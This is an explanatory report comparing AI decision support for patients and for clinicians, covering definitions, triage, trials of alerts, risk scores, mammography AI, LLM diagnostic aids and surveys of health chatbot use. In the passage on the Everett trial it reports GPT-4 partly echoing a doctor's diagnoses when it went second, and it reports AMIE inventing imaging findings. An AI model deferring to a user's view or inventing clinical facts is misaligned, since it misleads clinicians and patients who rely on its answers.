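# AI Decision Support for Patients and for Clinicians: What Each Does and How to Evaluate It

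## Two kinds of decision support in medicine

Decision support in medicine is software that gives information or recommendations to a person making a health decision. For decades that person was nearly always a doctor or a nurse. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton et al., 2020) traces such programs to the 1970s, when they were slow, connected poorly with other systems and were seldom used outside academic settings. Patients now have their own tools, many of which are health chatbots, conversational tools for health questions. These chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes answers to questions asked in ordinary language. Doctors may consult the same model. Whether a good result with one group carries over to the other depends on what each user brings to the tool and does with its output.

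### One patient, two tools

A 58-year-old woman who notices a new tightness in her chest after breakfast might type two sentences into a chatbot on her phone and ask whether she should worry. The chatbot has only those two sentences and whatever she adds if it asks. She may not mention that she was short of breath on the stairs, because she thinks the climb caused it. That omission would matter because tightness and breathlessness are both possible signs of heart trouble, according to the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2021), a digest of the US guideline on chest pain. Its advice for acute symptoms is to call 9-1-1 immediately. According to a commentary from the American Heart Association, doctors probably underdiagnose cardiac chest pain in women, who more often have accompanying symptoms.

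After she reads the reply, she decides on her own whether to call an ambulance, ask a neighbor for a lift or lie down. No one checks that she understood the reply, and if she lies down, no clinician learns that she asked.

An hour later she is in an emergency department. Staff have recorded an electrocardiogram (ECG), which someone should review within ten minutes of her arrival under the guideline. They have also drawn blood to measure troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A doctor has heard her story, asked about the stairs, and now enters the findings into a program that estimates her risk. The doctor knows what the program leaves out and recommends whether she should go home or stay. The doctor enters that judgment in her record, where other staff will act on it and can question it.

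Doctors use their tool only for patients who have come to the hospital. The chatbot's advice influences who comes, so bad advice can keep a patient away from the hospital, where someone might have caught the mistake.

### The two definitions and their neighbors

Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations to help them make decisions about a patient's care. Patient-facing decision support is software that gives patients or caregivers information or recommendations to help them make their own health decisions.

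Official sources often use the term more loosely. *The Basics*, a page on a US government health technology site, includes patients among the users of clinical decision support and lists tools ranging from alerts and diagnostic aids to documentation templates and order sets (ready-made bundles of orders for a given condition). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drew a sharper line in *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software* (2017), a draft since superseded. There, "clinical decision support" meant software for professionals, while "patient decision support software" served patients and caregivers and had to make its recommendations in terms a patient could understand. From here on, this report uses "clinical decision support" in the narrower sense of software for professionals, which is more useful for working out what a trial result applies to. The intended user also affects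 whether US law treats a program as a medical device, the subject of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

Patient decision aids are older than chatbots and have been tested in far more trials. An aid explains the decision a patient faces, gives evidence on the benefits and harms of each option, and helps her work out which benefits and harms matter most to her. The Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) pooled 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants, covering 71 different decisions, from cancer screening to joint replacement. Compared with usual care, the aids raised patients' knowledge by about 12 points on a 100-point scale and nearly doubled the share who judged their risks accurately. Fewer patients who used aids left the decision to the clinician, and regret about the decision did not differ between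 the groups.

A decision aid counts as patient-facing decision support only if it is software, so a printed leaflet does not qualify. The strong results for decision aids do not carry over to the woman with the tight chest, because a decision aid starts from a known set of options, and its developers assemble the evidence on those options in advance. She has no diagnosis or list of options, and no one has prepared an answer to what she typed.

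Symptom checkers are closer to her situation. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers and Diagnostic Decision Support*, describe them as websites or apps in which laypeople enter symptoms and receive possible diagnoses and advice on whether, how urgently and where to seek care. They are also decision support for patients. Traditional symptom checkers use a questionnaire with fixed answer choices, whereas a chatbot accepts free text on any subject. Some products now combine the two.

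A broader label comes from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US federal health agency. It funded a collaborative on "patient-centered clinical decision support" that ran from 2021 to 2025, according to AHRQ's *The Clinical Decision Support Innovation Collaborative* (2025). The term covers a spectrum of tools for patients and for clinicians, and AHRQ's *How Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support Can Strengthen Shared Decision Making* (2025) names four things that place a tool on it:

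- knowledge: whether the tool draws on research into outcomes that matter to patients;
- data: whether it takes in patients' preferences and the information they report themselves;
- delivery: whether it reaches patients directly, through an app, a portal or text messages;
- use: whether it helps patient and clinician to decide together.

An AHRQ project on chronic pain built two tools that both count as patient-centered, one for patients to use and one for their clinicians. Patients enter their symptoms and treatment preferences into an app, MyPain, and receive educational material. Clinicians use PainManager, a dashboard inside the health record that displays those entries and adds treatment recommendations drawn from guidelines.

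In *New Performance Measurement Framework for Realizing Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, Dullabh, Zott and colleagues (2025) describe patient-centeredness as a continuum. This suits designers who want clinicians' software to take more account of patients. It is less helpful to someone reading a trial, who can't tell from the term "patient-centered" whether patients or clinicians used the tool. In a later review, *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, Dullabh, Zott and colleagues (2026) note that relatively few papers deal with tools that patients use themselves.

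### How a tool turns input into advice

Three mechanisms account for most of the tools in question, and none of them belongs to one kind of user.

A rule-based alert is a message that appears when a set condition is met. When a doctor orders aspirin, for example, the program checks the patient's recorded allergies and shows a warning if aspirin is among them. A more intricate rule, one of the FDA's 2017 examples, applies to adults on a ventilator with acute respiratory distress syndrome. If the oxygen pressure in the patient's blood is between 50 and 60 mm Hg, the program suggests raising the oxygen fraction by 0.1, unless it is already at 1.0. *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems* (2026) describes clinicians and developers turning medical knowledge into rules, evaluating them and then validating them in clinical settings, over several rounds that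 take up clinicians' time. The resulting alerts are easy to trace and always the same for the same input. But according to *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* (2025), most current clinical decision support still consists of such alerts, which often lack specificity, come at a bad moment or miss the clinical context.

A statistical risk score adds up several findings and links the total to how often an outcome occurred among earlier patients. The doctor in the emergency department might use the HEART score, named for its five items: history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin. Each item earns 0, 1 or 2 points (*HEART Score Distribution and Association with In-Hospital Management and Outcomes*, 2026). A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 6 moderate and 7 to 10 high. Suppose the woman gets one point each for history, age and risk factors, and none for her ECG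 and troponin. Her total is 3, which is low risk. A colleague who found the same history highly suspicious would give it 2 points, raising the woman's total to 4, which is moderate risk. In the original study, that change would have meant admission instead of going home.

Such disagreement is common. Jewett, Hollman and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics and Outcomes of Patients*, note that history is the item on which clinicians agree least, although it is also among the best predictors. When they compared duplicate scorings in their own data, the totals matched exactly in 66 of 103. The link from points to probability is looser still. Jewett and colleagues collect the rates of major cardiac events (in the original study, a heart attack, a procedure to reopen or bypass an artery, or death) from three studies:

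| Study | Low score | Moderate score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 2.5% | 20.3% | 72.7% |
| Multicenter validation, same research group | 0.99% | 11.6% | 65.2% |
| Large US validation | 0.2% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

One in five patients with a moderate score had an event in the original study, compared with one in a hundred in the US study. Jewett and colleagues could not explain the gap. The three groups rank in the same order everywhere, but a doctor who wants a probability has to know which population it came from. Machine-learning models extend the same idea by having a computer find the patterns in large sets of past data.

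An LLM has no fixed set of inputs or outputs. It produces a reply piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the conversation so far, based on patterns in the text it learned from. The woman can type anything, and the reply may contain a list of causes, a recommendation, a question back to her, or all of these. The same input can produce different replies, which Kopka and Feufel include among the open problems in testing such systems. An LLM can also state falsehoods fluently, which AHRQ's *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (2025) lists among the main dangers. Developers can reduce such errors by connecting the model to a trusted database.

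Some products use the LLM only for the conversation. Symptomate, a public symptom checker, offers a choice between a questionnaire and a chat. Both use the same probabilistic engine, which covers more than 900 diseases and 1,800 symptoms. The engine picks the most informative next question and estimates the most likely conditions and the right level of care. In the chat version, an LLM extracts symptoms from the user's messages and passes them to the engine. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026), a study from the product's maker, Infermedica, reports that this step had a precision of 73% in preliminary internal checks on 2,500 messages, so roughly one extracted item in four was wrong. The chat still performed about as well as the questionnaire on 120 written test cases, but users' descriptions of their own symptoms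 may be harder to interpret than those cases.

### The vocabulary of triage

Triage means deciding how urgently a person needs care and at what level. The recommended course of action, such as self-care, a routine appointment or an ambulance, is called the disposition. Emergency doctors also use this word for the decision to admit a patient or send them home. Under-triage is advice that is less urgent than the case needs, and over-triage is advice that is more urgent.

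Triage does not require a diagnosis. In *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) give the example of someone with severe chest pain and breathlessness, whom an app should send to emergency care even if the cause is unknown. They consider this kind of advice more useful to laypeople than a list of diagnoses.

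Researchers usually test triage with vignettes, which are written descriptions of invented or reconstructed patients, and score each response against a reference answer, usually set by a panel of clinicians. Kopka and Feufel trace the standard method to a 2015 study of symptom checkers that used 45 vignettes, 15 each for emergencies, non-emergencies and self-care. Two physicians rated every case independently and discussed their disagreements, and a researcher then typed the cases into each program. Many of the vignettes came from medical textbooks. Clinicians tend to write such cases already knowing the diagnosis and test results, so the vignettes resemble what the emergency doctor knows far more than what the woman typed.

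The triage scale also affects whether advice counts as correct. Symptomate has five levels and separates calling an ambulance from traveling to the emergency room oneself. The 2015 study put both under "emergency." If the reference answer for our patient were an ambulance, advice to drive to the hospital would count as correct on the three-level scale but as under-triage on the five-level one.

### Three mixed cases

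NHS England's *Supporting clinical decisions with health information technology* cites BMJ Best Practice, a source of step-by-step clinical guidance, as an example of clinical decision support. If a patient looks up chest pain there to decide whether to go to the hospital, it is patient-facing decision support on that occasion, although its intended use, the purpose for which the maker offers it, has not changed. The definitions apply to uses of a product, so one product can fall under both. A general-purpose chatbot, for example, becomes clinical decision support when a doctor asks it about a patient. Evidence that BMJ Best Practice helps doctors does not show that a patient will find the right page or understand it.

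Some clinics have an LLM draft replies to patients' online portal messages. A nurse receives each draft and decides what to send, so this is clinical decision support. That classification assumes the nurse really does decide. Dullabh and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages containing errors. More than half failed to correct every error, and 35% to 45% sent faulty drafts unedited. Patients who receive an unedited draft are in effect getting advice directly from the software. An evaluation of such a system therefore has to cover the messages patients receive as well as the quality of the drafts.

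The kind of decision support depends on who receives the advice, not on who enters the information. In an example from *Patient- and Caregiver-Informed Considerations for the Design and Implementation* (Desai, 2026), a portal tool asks a patient about a cough and sends a summary to the doctor, who chooses the next step. *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out* (2026) concerns emergency patients with chest pain who enter their own histories on a computer to provide data for the risk scores that clinicians use. In both cases, the patient supplies the information and a professional receives the advice.

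A risk score that a doctor and patient read together can be both kinds of decision support. While the doctor works out the score, it is clinical decision support. Once the doctor shows the patient the screen and asks whether she would rather stay for more tests or go home, it also supports her decision. Chest Pain Choice, a pictogram from the Mayo Clinic, is used in this kind of conversation. *The Fast and the Furious*, a review of rapid protocols for low-risk chest pain, summarizes a single-center randomized trial in which patients who shared decisions this way knew more and felt less conflicted than patients under usual care. They also chose admission for further testing less often, by 19 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6 to 31). The trial tested the pictogram and the conversation together, so it doesn't show how well the pictogram would work on a phone at home, without an ECG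 or a doctor to ask.

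## What tools for clinicians do and what trials of them show

Software for clinicians affects patients only if a clinician acts on its output. Developers usually report how often that output is correct, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool needs to know whether patients do better when their clinicians have it. The most useful trials therefore compare clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who don't.

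The main types of tool differ in when their output appears and in how much work they create for the user:

| Function | What goes in | What comes out | When the clinician sees it | What the clinician can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert or reminder | Orders and data already in the record | A warning or a prompt | While placing an order, or when a result arrives | Change the order or dismiss the message |
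| Risk prediction | Vital signs, test results, history | A score, often with an alarm above a set level | At any point during the patient's stay | Examine, test, treat or wait |
| Image reading | A scan or live video | A risk score, marks on suspicious areas, or both | While reading the scan or doing the procedure | Look again at the marked area, then act or move on |
| List of possible diagnoses | Symptoms and signs that the clinician types in | A list of conditions to consider | After taking the history and examining the patient | Test for a condition not yet considered |
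| LLM that answers questions | A case and a question in ordinary language | A written answer | Whenever the clinician asks | Ask more, adopt the answer or reject it |
| LLM that reviews a consultation | The clinician's notes as they grow | Comments on the diagnosis and treatment | During the visit, without asking | Revise the plan or leave it |

### Alerts and risk predictions

An alert has a good chance of helping when it calls for one urgent action and reaches the people who can take it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial at four stroke centers that began using an alert at different times, in random order. The software checked brain scans for a blocked large artery, and a group messaging system connected the team. Among 243 patients who had a clot removed, the procedure started about 11 minutes sooner with the alert. The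 researchers designed the trial to measure time, so it can't show whether patients recovered better.

Risk prediction tools cover more patients and vaguer conditions, and one of them, the Epic Sepsis Model, is a well-known failure. It estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When outside researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had caught only 33% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alarms were for patients who had sepsis. Its area under the curve, which is the probability that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it, was 0.63. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

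The published figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model would have flagged about 22 of those and missed 44, while raising alarms in roughly 159 stays without sepsis. A doctor who dismissed every alarm would have been right about seven times in eight. Alert overload does harm because staff learn from experience that most alarms are false and then dismiss the few that are real.

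Doctors at the bedside could hardly have discovered the problem because, as Sánchez points out, they see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge from them how a model performs across a population. A hospital has to check the model's performance against its own records, ideally before it turns the alerts on.

A hospital has to test a model on its own patients even if the model worked well elsewhere. Models can pick up shortcuts from their training data that may not hold at a new site. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a certain blood test only when they already suspect sepsis. A model trained there may learn to treat the order itself as a warning sign, and it will raise false alarms at a hospital that runs the test on everyone. Simple scores such as HEART can also perform worse at a new site.

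A model can also predict the wrong thing accurately. Another commercial algorithm in Sánchez's review used past health spending as a stand-in for illness when selecting patients for extra care. Because less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm missed many Black patients who needed it. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

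The randomized trials in the review cover image reading, stroke alerts and LLM help with diagnosis. None of them tests whether patients do better when their doctors see a risk prediction. Primary care has a similar gap, since only five of the 11 studies in the systematic review *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* report any outcome for patients.

### Image reading

The best evidence for any clinician tool comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI. The software sorted the mammograms by risk. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist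 read those with low or intermediate risk and two read those with high risk. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

An earlier analysis of the same trial, which Sánchez summarizes, found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Detecting more cancers is not necessarily beneficial, since some would never have caused symptoms, and a single reader might also have missed dangerous ones. Gommers and colleagues therefore counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

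There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers with AI, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 18% more. The trial therefore shows that reading with AI was not appreciably worse on this measure, but not that it was better. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of all cancers, against 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, the same as double reading. Detection improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not yet spread into surrounding tissue. Nobody has yet measured whether fewer women die or how many are treated unnecessarily.

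Breast cancer detection was also higher with AI in routine screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of 463,094 women in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women for further tests. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither comparison was randomized, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

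The effect of AI also depends on whether it assists a radiologist or replaces one. In a Korean study where a single radiologist read each mammogram, AI assistance raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. In a second Swedish study, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and detection stayed about the same. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools these two studies with the large Swedish trial but advises against using the pooled result, because the three studies addressed different questions.

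Software can also mark possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, on live video during a colonoscopy. Sánchez describes two randomized trials of this software. In the first, with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients examined with the software and 40.4% of those examined without it. Most of the increase came from small adenomas. In the second, with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. Neither trial followed patients to see whether fewer of them developed cancer.

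These tools may succeed partly because a doctor can check a marked spot by looking at it, as Sánchez suggests, but that can't be the whole explanation. In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, an AI model was better than 78% of them at telling normal from abnormal, yet access to it did not improve their accuracy on average. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, attributed this to radiologists giving the model's output too little weight. In the Swedish trial, by contrast, part of the benefit did not depend on radiologists accepting the software's output, because the software determined how many of them read each mammogram, and that alone could reduce their workload.

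### Lists of possible diagnoses

A program that lists possible diagnoses is meant to stop a doctor from settling too early on one explanation. Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, tested one such program, Isabel Pro, in the DDX-BRO trial at four Swiss emergency departments. Each department alternated between periods with and without the program, in random order. The researchers chose patients whose problems were hard to diagnose: abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting, or vague complaints such as weakness.

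A nurse entered the patient's basic details and main symptom. A resident (a doctor in specialist training) took the history, examined the patient, added any other symptoms and signs that seemed relevant, and received a list of conditions to consider. The resident then ordered tests as usual and discussed the case with a senior doctor.

The main outcome was any of four signs of a possible diagnostic problem within 14 days: unplanned medical care, a changed diagnosis, an unexpected move to intensive care, or death. At least one occurred in 100 of 559 patients (18%) with the program and 119 of 645 (18%) without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.30), where 1 means equal odds in both groups.

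This was disappointing for a program that had performed best in a 2016 review, with a pooled accuracy of 89%. The doctors used it for all but 40 patients in the periods when they were supposed to, so they had not simply ignored it. Hautz and colleagues point to the difference between a written case and an emergency department. In a written case, the doctor gets all the relevant facts at once and can go wrong only in reasoning, and a list of conditions can correct some of those mistakes. In a real department, the facts arrive one by one, nobody may ask the crucial question, and the doctor is often looking after several patients and being interrupted. The program works from what the doctor types, so it can't supply a finding that nobody collected.

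Two features of the trial may have hidden a small benefit. The senior doctors were already providing a second opinion on every case, which left the program less to correct. The outcome also included problems that better diagnosis could have done little about. When other specialists reviewed 100 of the records, they found a missed chance to make the right diagnosis in only 54% of the patients who had counted as having a problem.

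Other general-purpose tools have done no better. Hautz and colleagues cite a Belgian trial with 10,663 patients, in which software that suggested laboratory tests to family doctors made no difference to diagnostic errors. They also cite an outpatient trial with 1,902 patients, where the tool did not affect the quality of care. Tools for a single disease have a better record. They made up most of the tools in a review of reviews that estimated a 9.9% improvement in diagnosis.

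An LLM's list of possible diagnoses may be no more useful than a list from older software. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which doctors who saw an LLM's list were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than doctors without advice. The confidence interval ran from 4 points worse to 9 points better.

### Doctors with an LLM, and the LLM alone

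Doctors can also describe a whole case to an LLM in their own words. The best-known early trial of this had a discouraging result, which is now mainly of historical interest because the model is several generations old. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) tested 50 US doctors in late 2023, who had an hour to work through up to six written cases drawn from real patients. Half could use GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, alongside their usual resources. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the evidence for and against each, picked the most likely one and proposed next steps.

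Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference of 2 percentage points could easily have arisen by chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but the comparison favored it. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, whereas most of the doctors had little practice with LLMs. Clinicians had also already gathered and summarized the facts of each case, so GPT-4 never had to interview a patient. These advantages weaken the conclusion, which many people drew, that doctors were making GPT-4 perform worse. The trial did not test why the doctors gained so little.

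A follow-up trial tested doctors' decisions about patient care rather than their diagnoses. It randomly assigned 92 doctors to work on five cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but took about two minutes longer per case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a more structured way of using GPT-4 on the earlier diagnostic cases. The doctor and the model each analyzed the case, and the program then listed where they agreed and disagreed and critiqued each diagnosis. Among the 70 doctors, those who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%, and those who wrote their own first scored 82%. The score with conventional resources alone was 75%. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly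 different from either group that used it.

The 75% came from the doctors who wrote their own analysis before seeing the model's. Their improvement to 82% compares a first attempt with a revised one, so some of it may reflect the chance to think again. After revision, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of these cases and fell in 8%.

The order also affected the model's answers. In a matched sample of cases, GPT-4's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, but 3% of the time when the model had. This suggests that when the model went second, it was partly repeating the doctor's opinion. Doctors would get a more independent check by asking for the model's view before sharing their own.

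Other recent studies also find gains. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with an LLM, but they also accepted some of its wrong answers. In a randomized trial with 68 medical students, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who could use ChatGPT-4o got the main diagnosis right in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those who could not. They also did better than ChatGPT-4o alone, so people using an LLM do not always do worse than the LLM by itself.

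*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real practice by using the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient, one of them with help from AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google. Specialists then judged the assessments without knowing which had been written with AMIE. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments written with AMIE and 24.3% of those written without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% and 37.4% respectively. In 6.5% of cases, the cardiologists who used AMIE reported that it had made up something probably significant, such as an imaging finding that was not in the report, although they could often get it to correct itself by questioning it. All the cases came from a single specialist center, and because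 they were past cases, the trial could not affect anyone's care.

An LLM's lead over doctors also looks smaller when it has to talk to patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had AMIE interview 100 patients by text before urgent care visits at a Boston clinic. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. Evaluators who did not know the source rated its diagnoses about as highly as those of the clinicians who saw the patients, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians had received AMIE's list beforehand, which may have influenced their diagnoses and plans. The study had no group of patients without AMIE, so it can't show whether the interviews improved care.

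### An LLM that reviews the consultation

AI Consult, a tool used in Penda Health's primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, checks clinicians' notes automatically, so they don't have to notice that they need help and find time to ask an LLM. While a clinician fills in the electronic record, the tool sends the notes, without the patient's name or other identifiers, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows comments on the diagnosis and treatment. A red alert means the model has classified something in the notes as wrong or harmful. The clinician can change the plan or keep it.

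The first results were encouraging. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* reports that OpenAI and Penda published the study, which covered nearly 40,000 visits. The results depended on fitting the tool into the clinicians' routine and encouraging them to use it. But fewer errors do not necessarily mean healthier patients, since many people recover despite a mistake.

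*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomized trial published in 2026 by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, measured patient outcomes. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

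After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio for failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which suggests fewer failures with the tool, although the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with it. This reversal may be due to the uneven spread of the two groups across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but under 9% of those in the other group. The adjusted result corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The tool may therefore have a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

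Experts who reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in those written by clinicians with AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues take this as evidence of better care, but it may partly reflect better record-keeping, because the tool comments on what clinicians write. The trial found no improvement in the specific decisions it measured, such as whether patients with a fever got the right antibiotics or adults with high blood pressure were diagnosed. Visits took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the tool did not noticeably slow the clinics down.

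The effect was modest partly because clinicians often did not follow the tool's advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28.4%. An override rate alone can't show whether clinicians used good judgment, because they should override bad advice. Here, the panel's ratings suggest that they passed over a good deal of sound advice.

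Clinicians also accepted some bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a review in which doctors checked 1,469 records from the same clinics from an earlier period, in 2024. They found harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, the tool's advice led clinicians to remove a risk from their own first drafts. In 62% of visits, clinicians left their notes unchanged.

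Treatment failure was also rare to begin with, which left little room for improvement, and the clinics already audited their clinicians' work. In such clinics, a tool may do most of its good in a few unusual cases. A Penda clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) about a child she would normally have sent home. AI Consult prompted her to look again, a specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child started medication and may need surgery. One such case barely changes an average over thousands of patients with coughs and fevers. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients.

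## What patients ask health chatbots and what they do with the answers

Patients choose their own chatbots, whereas hospitals choose the software their doctors use, and some run a trial first. No medical record shows what patients asked a chatbot or what they did next, so the evidence comes mostly from surveys, in which people report what they remember doing, and from chatbot companies' logs of what people typed.

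### How many people ask, and who they are

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of US adults use chatbots for health, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. According to the published questionnaire (Pew Research Center, 2026), Pew first asked people whether they ever use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and 51% said yes. Those people then saw eight health-related reasons for using one, and anyone who chose at least one counted as a health user.

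KFF (2026), a US health policy organization, got a similar result by asking separately about AI use for physical and mental health over the past year. Of the 1,343 adults it polled in February and March 2026, 29% had used AI for physical health, 16% for mental health and 32% for at least one of them.

Other surveys produced lower figures. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report 25% from a survey by Gallup and the nonprofit West Health. An earlier Pew survey found 22%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*. A second KFF poll (2026), which counted only people who use AI for health at least once a month, found 29%.

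| Source | Survey dates | Adults surveyed | Who counted as a user | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fierce Healthcare, on Pew's earlier survey | October 2025 | 5,111 | Gets health information from chatbots at least sometimes | 22% |
| Raynes and Maese | October to December 2025 | Over 5,500 | Has used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice | 25% |
| KFF, first poll | February to March 2026 | 1,343 | Used AI for physical or mental health in the past year | 32% |
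| KFF, second poll | May 2026 | 2,480 | Uses AI for health at least monthly | 29% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever uses chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

The figures differ partly because the surveys were taken at different times. KFF's question about monthly use is the best measure of growth because KFF had asked about it before, in June 2024, when the share was 17%. Wording also affects the results, since someone who rarely asks a chatbot about health could count in Pew's June survey but not in its October one. A list of specific reasons probably also helps people remember, because they may not think of a question about a cholesterol result as seeking "health information or advice." That may be why Gallup's question, which set no time limit, produced a lower figure than KFF's question about a single year.

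OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) gives a far higher estimate, that three in five US adults had used AI for their health in the previous three months. According to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), the company's research included a survey of ChatGPT users. If the estimate comes from that survey, it can't represent US adults as a whole, because about half of them use no chatbot.

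All these figures leave out some exposure to AI, because people can read AI health advice without having looked for it. In KFF's first poll, 68% of adults had used a search engine to look for health information, and many search engines now place an AI-written summary above the results.

In Pew's June survey, using AI for health was most common among Asian Americans, adults under 50, college graduates and people with high incomes. Sixty percent of people who were more excited than concerned about AI's spread used it for health, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned. Income made less difference in KFF's May poll, where about three in ten people at every income level used AI for health monthly. KFF also found that 30% of uninsured adults had asked AI about mental health in the past year, compared with 14% of insured adults, and that people under 30 were more than three times as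 likely to have done so as people 50 or older.

These surveys cover only the United States, but company logs cover much of the world. OpenAI says that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare each day, and that a quarter of its 800 million regular users do so each week. *Health Check*, by Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah, reports over 50 million health questions a day to Microsoft's consumer products, including Bing. These totals include students doing homework and doctors at work, so they overstate the number of patients.

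### The decisions behind the questions

*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what people type. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, sampled more than 500,000 health conversations with the consumer version of Copilot from January 2026, about 22% of them from the United States. To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations. Software removed names and other identifying details, an LLM briefly summarized each conversation, and a classifier assigned each one to one of 12 categories by purpose.

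General health information was the largest category, at just over 40% of conversations. Nearly one in five conversations were openly about the user's own symptoms, test results or condition, or those of someone in their care. The true share is probably higher, because the classifier labeled questions as general when their purpose was unclear. For example, a question about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, might come from a pharmacy student or from someone who has just started taking it.

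Patients and caregivers ask chatbots for help with six main decisions. The table shows how often they ask about each one, where someone has measured it. The last column gives each topic's share of all Copilot health conversations, calculated by multiplying the topic's share of its category by the category's share of all those conversations. A dash means the source gives no separate figure.

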